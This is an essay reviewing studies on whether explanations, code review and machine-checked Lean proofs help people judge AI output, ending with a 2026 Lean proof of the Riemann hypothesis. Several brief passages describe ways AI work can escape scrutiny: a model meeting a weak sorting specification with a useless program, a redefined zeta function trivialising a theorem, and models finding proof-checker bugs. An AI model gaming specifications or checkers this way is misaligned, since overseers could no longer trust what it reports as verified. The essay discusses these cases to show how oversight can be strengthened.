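An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, using factual questions instead of mathematics. They chose 12 two-choice questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight of them with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The system's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

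| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | × 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | × 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | × 1.08 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | × 1.04 |

The last column gives the factor by which a person's agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right. Without an explanation, the factor was below 1 because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer seems more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when the AI was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. However, people already agreed with most of the wrong answers, so agreement with those had less room to rise. Even with an explanation, the factor was still slightly below 1, which means a person's agreement slightly lowered the odds that the answer was right.

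Sources were more useful. They raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. They did this even though people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. (Those who chose to open one may have been more careful anyway.)

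Some of the errors were easy to check. One explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, then concluded that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, although 213 is only about half of 430. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The questions differed too, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap. Most people still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, so making an error easy to find doesn't help if readers don't look for it.

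In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or trivia. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59% to 60%, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

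In a second experiment with new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", while the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on this with the longest versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

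The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. People's ratings separated right from wrong answers better in these cases than with normal explanations. The improvement came from a statement of confidence, which readers have to take on trust, rather than an argument they could check, so a model that is confidently wrong would still mislead them.

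### Reasoning that trains a model well

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found that the reasoning that is best for training a model can differ from the reasoning that is easiest for people to follow, so developers cannot count on improving both at once. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time, using four kinds of reasoning as worked examples: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and guaranteed-correct steps generated by a conventional program.

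Training on the original reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. But the original reasoning got the worst ratings when 100 people each rated five examples of one kind. It scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether people could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's steps. People also found it the most mentally demanding. The program's steps were the easiest to follow but among the least useful for training.

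This supports using one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions. But the participants only rated how clear the reasoning was, and nobody tested whether they could find mistakes in it. The questions were also simple, and the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the best training material for a larger model might be different.

### Problems the reader cannot solve

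Zhou and colleagues' undergraduates could have solved the grade-school problems themselves and compared their answers with the model's. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to rule this out by giving high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five conditions, with 25 people in each.

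| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | × 1.1 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | × 1.4 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | × 1.3 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | × 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | × 1.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This does not quite support their conclusion that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only showing people arguments both for and against an answer raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones in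 this sample. However, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

In every condition, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. Even with the best explanations, a person's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.4, so if half of a model's answers are right, an accepted one has about a 59% chance of being right.

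People's sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had judged an answer correctly. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% for those who did not find it helpful.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, people who saw only the model's answer correctly judged whether it was right 80% of the time. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, this fell to 47%, about the same as guessing. Showing the full reasoning raised it to 59%, and showing arguments on both sides raised it to 57%. The groups are small and based on people's own opinion of their ability, but the results suggest that explanations help people who can't solve a problem much less than being able to solve it would.

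Zhou and colleagues argue that checking is a different task from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. They expect their layouts to help with spreadsheets and medical diagnosis. A layout that shows where each value came from should plausibly help with answers whose steps the reader can judge, such as the conference schedule with 100 requirements. However, a graph with hundreds of boxes might be harder to read than one for a seven-step problem.

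The results are unlikely to hold for answers whose steps depend on knowledge the reader lacks. For example, a graph can show that a chemistry solution uses a certain reaction, but not whether that reaction occurs under the stated conditions. None of these experiments tested explanations from a model trained to hide errors from human readers.

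## Can people who cannot program judge code from an explanation?

People who ask a model for a program but cannot program have to rely on an explanation of what it does, whereas a student checking a mathematical solution can read every step. Many business users are already in this position, because chatbots often analyze spreadsheets by writing and running code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such people can find the mistakes in an analysis from a plain-language explanation.

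Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person judged a model's work on eight tasks, which used 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a fictional TV company. The model, a version of Llama 3.1, wrote code until it ran without an error message, then explained its methods and results. Participants never saw the code. The researchers checked every explanation by hand and corrected it where necessary, so that it described the code fully and accurately.

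Participants had good reasons to read carefully. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person. Some flaws that Virk and Liu considered safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision, went unnoticed.

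Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain why these marketing professionals missed flaws. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, and most of them didn't notice. In another task, the model looked for the settings that would maximize sales but kept each one within its past range. This ruled out the obvious strategy of spending more on advertising than before, and nobody pointed that out. Participants were better at noticing faulty steps than omitted ones. But 72% of the 79 flaws they reported involved technical content, so they were able to criticise some unfamiliar methods.

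Every answer in the study had at least one flaw, so the results do not show how often these readers would reject a good analysis. Some of the flaws, such as leaving out the delayed effect of advertising, were missed opportunities more than errors, and overlooking one of them is less serious than accepting a wrong number.

### One price out of a range

The mistake in the pricing task was more obvious. The question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model calculated sales only at $1,000, so its calculation could not show whether $850 or $1,150 would have been better. A reader can find this mistake without any statistics by comparing the range in the question with the single price in the explanation, and five of the ten participants found it.

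Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlook a model's decisions when they appear within paragraphs, or accept them because they can't think of an alternative. They tested both ideas with 18 new participants. Each person saw four explanations divided into separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each decision. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing answer in separate steps alone noticed the single price, compared with four of the other nine, who also saw alternatives.

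Separate steps may have made the single price easier to see, as clearer layouts seemed to help students find errors in mathematical solutions. The alternatives gave readers more to evaluate, and many were technical. For example, the model had used one measure of prediction error, and the alternatives were two others.

With groups this small, these differences could be due to chance. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so its results can't be compared exactly with the original five out of ten. This flaw was the only one that separate steps made much easier to find. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have encouraged people to think harder.

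### Mistakes that stay in the code

A program can fail because its approach does not suit the task or because the code does not carry out the approach. An explanation of the approach can reveal only the first kind of failure.

Virk and Liu illustrate both with a task in which the model had to choose a method for predicting sales. It compared two and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared prediction errors, so a typical error is its square root, about 11,573 in whatever units the sales data uses. The explanation gave neither this figure nor the average level of sales, so a reader could not tell whether the predictions were any good. Someone who cannot program can still object to that omission. But the code also calls a function that does not exist, and no reader could learn this from the explanation.

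When somebody runs a program that calls a missing function, the program stops with an error message, so the mistake does little harm. Mistakes that let the program finish with wrong numbers are more dangerous. Tests can catch some of them and formal verification can rule out others, but an explanation alone can do neither. Virk and Liu left such mistakes out of their study, but ordinary users face them in addition to the flaws that the participants missed.

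*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) draws on scientists' chat logs and interviews with 14 researchers at an American university, many of whom had to write code in languages they did not know well. One had asked ChatGPT to turn the methods described in a scientific paper into a signal-processing program. The program smoothed the data over a window twice as long as it should have been, and the code under the comment "merge close bursts" never merged anything. The researcher had accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

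Another researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a script of about 250 lines that collected camera data. ChatGPT returned a version without the code that turned the cameras on, and the researcher discovered the next day that the script had recorded nothing overnight. Even an accurate description of the new feature could have failed to reveal the missing lines.

Four of the 14 scientists used the model's own explanations to check its code. One trusted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". O'Brien calls this strategy circular. An explanation from the model that wrote the code can still be useful if the reader can check it, as with the list of 80 pairs for sorting 16 numbers. But a paragraph about what a function does makes a factual claim, which readers haven't checked if they never consult the function's documentation. Several of the scientists used the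 chatbot because they found documentation hard to use.

Relying on explanations may be less common than these interviews suggest. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, in which researchers described a recent programming task and how they judged the AI's work. Researchers ran the code in 52.8% of the accounts and read it in 19.4%. Only 2.8% of the accounts mentioned asking the AI to explain its code, 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. People may have left out some of their checks, so the true shares could be higher.

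The researchers' confidence in their judgement was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was higher among those who had more confidence in the AI or in their own ability to do the task. This is consistent with trust in the AI partly replacing checking, but brief written accounts are too imprecise to establish that.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that what matters is whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between user and model, such as a known result or a hand calculation. People who cannot program can do some of these checks. One respondent made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the program on them. In the pricing task, a manager could ask for predicted sales at every $50 from $800 to $1,200. If the table had one row instead of nine, the omission would be obvious, although a full table would not show that the predictions were right.

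### Programmers judging a single check

Being able to read code does not solve the problem either. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who could read the programming language Python, two thirds of them professional developers. The participants judged assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program with an error if a condition is false. Some researchers hope that people can review short assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program.

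Each participant saw ten short functions. For each function, they read a description of what it should do, working code, and a language model's assertion about its result, then had to decide whether the assertion was correct.

One of the functions takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns "true" if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. For this function, Kaufman and colleagues discuss an assertion that has two errors. In effect, the assertion holds if the function returned "false" or if the list contains two numbers with different values that are closer together than the threshold.

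First, the assertion checks nothing when the function returns "false". Suppose the list is 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 and the threshold is 0.5. The right answer is "true", because 1.0 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart. If a faulty function returns "false", the assertion still passes.

The second error is the condition that the two values must differ. It is presumably meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also excludes separate entries that are equal. Suppose the list is 2.0, 2.0 and 9.0 and the threshold is again 0.5. The right answer is "true", because the first two entries are 0 apart. The assertion skips that pair and compares only numbers that are 7 apart, so it reports an error in a function that works. The condition should have compared positions in the list instead of values.

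In the experiment, an assertion counted as incorrect only if it could reject a right result. The second error makes the assertion incorrect in this sense, while the first makes it incomplete. Only 17.6% of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong. Translating such an assertion into everyday language may not help, because "two different numbers" can mean two entries in the list or two unequal values, and the error is confusing these two meanings.

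Overall, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their acceptance therefore raised the odds that an assertion was correct by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.739/0.510), much the same as with the best explanations in Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. Those with more programming experience did no better.

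Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain language. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others were too strict, too weak or wrong. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment. Participants seemed to do worse when a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, judging 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact ones. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

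Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that would make it fail, often to confirm a suspicion. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, including seven of the 11 that were mistaken.

The assertions came from models that were old by 2026. A newer model would probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but that alone would not make people better at recognising those that remain.

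### Dividing a program into parts

A study of how people repair programs offers more hopeful evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, began with faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. They used a language model to divide each program into small named functions and describe what each part was for. They checked that this had not changed the program's behavior by comparing the two versions' results on a set of tests.

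The researchers wanted a measure of how much a particular division helps someone repair a program. They called it assistive value and defined it as

η = ∫ eval(t) dt, from t = 0 to T,

where eval(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and the person has an hour. If they repair it completely at the 20-minute mark, with no partial progress before that, the value is 20 × 0.4 + 40 × 1 = 48. If they need 40 minutes, it is 40 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 36. The researchers measured this value for various divisions and asked people what had helped or hindered them. They then gave the model five pairs of better and worse divisions as examples to learn from.

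Thirty programmers took part, 11 of them experts. The experts fully repaired 56.7% of the original programs and 90% of the divided ones. The non-experts improved from 30% to 63.3%, slightly above the experts' rate on the original programs. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests on average.

People who compared two divisions without repairing the program picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 picked correctly 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. A developer who chooses a style of explanation by asking users which they prefer could therefore choose badly.

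The "non-experts" in this study were programmers who could solve medium-difficulty exercises on LeetCode, a practice website. They also knew that the programs they were repairing were wrong, so the study does not show whether dividing a program would have stopped them from accepting a faulty one. Wen and colleagues left open whether the method helps people who cannot program and whether it works for subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

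Later studies are discouraging on both points, though none has tested this method directly. Virk and Liu divided explanations into steps for people who could not program, and this clearly helped with at most one obvious flaw. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed half of the incorrect assertions, even though each was very short. In the experiment on training for human approval, which Wen and Zhong also led, incorrect programs ended up with fewer helper functions, the opposite of what helped people here. A limit on program length may have caused this, but the result suggests that developers should not expect models to divide their programs helpfully without an incentive.

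It may be better to divide a program after writing it. GPT-4 solved 16.7% of the problems in one collection when the researchers asked it to write divided programs from the start, and 18.3% when it wrote programs normally. The difference is about two problems out of 120, so it may be due to chance. But dividing a finished program avoids the possible loss of accuracy, for the same reason that a separate translator can avoid a legibility tax.

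### Explaining a code review

In most software teams, someone reviews a proposed change before it becomes part of the shared code. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations affect how people use an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a change in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. They asked 34 people with programming experience to review nine changes from a real project with help from GPT-4o.

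| What accompanied the recommendation | Trust, out of 5 | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Reasons and explanations linked to the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

In each column, only the difference between the highest and lowest figures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An error in the random assignment paired some changes with certain kinds of explanation too often, so part of these differences may be due to the changes themselves.

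The AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision. The reasons therefore helped people reach the same decisions as the project, but they might have been just as effective at persuading people to follow bad advice. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to disagree with. Everyone who commented that they disagreed with the AI's reasoning, or doubted it, had the full explanations. The study included no wrong recommendations, so it is unknown whether this would help people reject one.

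Reviewers may also have skipped much of the text. The reasons averaged 320 words and the linked explanations another 473, which would take more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reviewers who received both texts spent an average of 166 seconds on each change, including the time they needed for the code.

### More code than people can review

Reviewers at work may have even less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer got accepted. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

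The average number of pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More people were also contributing, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
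|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people wrote review comments on about 39. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people commented on about 65 of them. Although reviewers commented on more changes than before, the number with no written comment from a person quadrupled, from about 61 to about 245. Some of those changes were probably simple enough not to need a comment.

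The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise, and fixes after acceptance did not become more common. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but these measures capture only mistakes that somebody notices. An error like the wrong smoothing window could remain in use for a long time. The results also come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools, and He and colleagues report the changes in reviewing as trends, without establishing what caused them.

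An AI reviewer can read every line without tiring, so it may find mistakes that a hurried person would miss. The study did not measure how often the company's AI reviewers accepted faulty code. That rate matters more as people comment on a smaller share of the changes. It could be high if the reviewing model tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

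## Can a machine-checked proof replace an explanation people can read?

When one language model reviews another's work, both may overlook the same mistake. A proof assistant, by contrast, is an ordinary program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. The proof has to be in a formal language that few people can read, but if the check is reliable, people may not need to read it.

### A small checker and a short statement

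*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. A statement B can go on the list only if it is an axiom of logic or if some statement A and "if A, then B" are already on it. A program can therefore check a proof just by comparing strings of symbols, regardless of what they mean or why the author chose those steps. A longer proof takes longer to check, but the rule for each line is the same.

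Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, has more elaborate rules but works on the same principle. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small trusted component, the kernel, must check every proof before Lean accepts it. It makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or whether the writer was honest. Earlier sections described verifiers that were sound only against provers of limited skill, but a more persuasive prover has no advantage with the kernel, because persuasive wording doesn't affect a comparison of symbols.

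A prover could still exploit a bug in the kernel. Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though he had not seen a model exploit one without being asked to. People usually guard against this by running the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

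None of these checkers can check whether a statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone asks a model for a sorting program and a proof that it works. They write the specification, the precise statement of what the program should do, as "for every input list, the numbers in the output list are in ascending order". The model could supply a useless program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the program meets the specification, and the kernel will accept a very short, correct proof of this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

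A person who relies on a machine-checked proof has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but everything else can be unreadable. The axioms matter because Lean lets an author skip part of a proof by writing "sorry", which shows up in the list as an extra axiom.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The most famous test of this approach concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum

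ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...,

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the primes follow their expected distribution.

Anthropic's language model, Claude, helped Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works there, to prove Riemann's conjecture, and he published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever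 written.

Alpöge published a four-page note with the code. According to Fukui, Alpöge did not publish a paper because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. His timeline of the discovery ends on 16 November, four days before the release. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he predicts that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately".

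The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge said three days later that the number was a joke. He apologized for the confusion and conceded that the code was full of junk, but pointed out that it compiles. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, still used the figure on 26 November to convert lines of code into pages, so the resulting estimate that a shortened proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages has no sound basis either.

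Other people began checking the code at once, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files on the day of the release. His page *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third checker reached its default time limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers declined the proof because they did not support one of its constructions. These failures of completeness slow the checking but do not let a false theorem through.

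On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

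- Is the formal statement right? It is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained identical files.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's and found them to be the same.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

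The comparison in the third answer guards against a simple trick. If a file redefined ζ as a function that always equals 1, ζ would have no zeros. "Every zero has real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on" would then be true and take a line or two to prove. The theorem would look the same, and the kernel would correctly accept its proof.

### Reading the statement

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out everything a person has to read, 24 lines including the list of axioms. In words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

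The clause about 1 is there because of how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. Loeffler and Michael Stoll observe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that if the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unconnected with primes. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference. But an expert had written a questionable statement of the best-known problem in his field, and other experts found the flaw by reading it.

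There is also more to check than the twenty-four lines, because they refer to definitions in Mathlib, which refer to other definitions. According to Sutherland's files, the five statements and everything they depend on come to 51,692 declarations. Nobody has to read all of these, since many are theorems that the kernel has checked, and mathematicians have used the main definitions for years. People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about it. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that its ζ is zero at every negative even number, which would probably be false if the definition were badly wrong.

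Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need the same scrutiny. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) discusses a manuscript by J. L. Nielsen, who called Alpöge's proof invalid because it contains trivially satisfied conditions. Such a condition in the final statement would make the proof useless, as the sorting example shows. Inside the proof it is harmless, because a later step that needed a stronger condition would not follow from the trivial one, and the kernel would reject it.

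### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Many mathematicians accept that the theorem is true but are still dissatisfied. The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three things a proof can provide: knowledge that a result is true, an understanding of why, and the means to build on it.

The case against unreadable proofs is older than Lean. Fukui summarizes a 1979 paper in which Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and they come to trust the result if it survives all this. The three did not believe that formally verifying programs could ever play the part that proofs play in mathematics.

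In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They observe that anyone can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anybody else. A mathematician who follows the argument has a reason to believe the theorem, but one who knows only that a program accepted it has to trust the program.

This difference is real for a specialist but much smaller for everyone else, because someone who can't follow advanced number theory has to take the experts' word for a readable proof. That person can, however, run a checker on Alpöge's files or rely on the many people who have. Specialists also take a lot on trust. Fukui points out that no referee read the whole original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles. The referees for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns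 the densest way to stack spheres, reportedly called themselves "99% certain" after years of work. Thomas Hales's project settled the matter with a formal proof, completed in 2014.

Readable proofs can also be wrong. Years after publishing one of his important papers, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma in it was wrong. He concluded that readers don't check a trusted author's technical arguments in detail and that only computers could guarantee correctness at scale. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that several people using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours. Masullo's text was legible enough for readers to point to what was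 wrong with it.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and amateur mathematician, had a similar experience with a proof of his own. He had written a long paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake because it would be hard to find in such a long paper, and advised him to formalize the argument in Lean. He did this with AI coding agents. To formalize the last step, he had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and he then saw that he had never proved it. He now strongly defends formal checking: "The machine did not arrive as a rival to a healthy institution." In his view, it took over a job that peer review could not finish for the largest and hardest proofs. He thinks De Millo and his co-authors were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would take place.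 He believes it now consists of choosing the formal statement beforehand and working out afterwards why the theorem is true.

The defenders have the better argument about truth, since it is hard to see what a human reader could add to the evidence that the hypothesis holds. But a kernel's check doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and many mathematicians regard that explanation as the point of their work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

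Within hours, readers could get a rough idea of why the hypothesis holds. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The hard part shows that certain sums over prime numbers never rise much above the square root of x, where x is the length of the sum. A standard argument then shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push such sums above this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, so none has real part less than 1/2 either. A reader who knows some analysis can see from this outline why the limit would prove the hypothesis, but the outline gives no reason to believe the limit holds, and establishing that takes up most of the proof.

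People can sometimes build on a result knowing only that it is true. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Programmers can rely on that guarantee without knowing the proof. Formal checking also lets people contribute to work they do not fully understand. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each took on one piece of a formal proof of the prime number theorem. Terence Tao, quoted by Lean (2026) on its Bluesky feed, thinks broad participation, including by AI, is "a net win" because "we have formal verification".

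Extending the method to other problems requires a person or model to identify the ideas in the proof and adapt them, not just confirm that the proof is correct. Liu (2026) notes in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent preprints did this on 29 November, nine days after the release. Both used the same strategy to prove the hypothesis for a further class of functions. Liu wrote one, and a company called AxiomMath wrote the other.

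### Readable versions

According to Jay, only one of the original files in Alpöge's proof contained any comments. The proof soon became much shorter, but this required rewriting it. Volunteers found that removing code the final theorems did not use would save only about 8%, and their reduced version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released two new editions that he, his colleagues and Claude had prepared.

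| Version | Date | Length | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Nothing, but almost no comments |
| Rubinstein's guide | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines of code | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines of code | Nothing |
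| Liu's written proof | End of November | About 700 pages | Whether the text is correct, until others have read it |

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the guide with three AI models. On his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes it as an aid to studying the proof and a work in progress.

Formal checking made it safer to rewrite the proof so drastically. Anyone who shortens a written proof may introduce a mistake, and somebody has to read the new version to check. Lean's kernel can recheck a formal proof after each change. The statements in Sernau's editions match the original character for character, but the editions use a different version of Mathlib. *The Twenty Lines* quotes Sutherland's warning that nobody has formally checked that the two versions of the definitions are equivalent.

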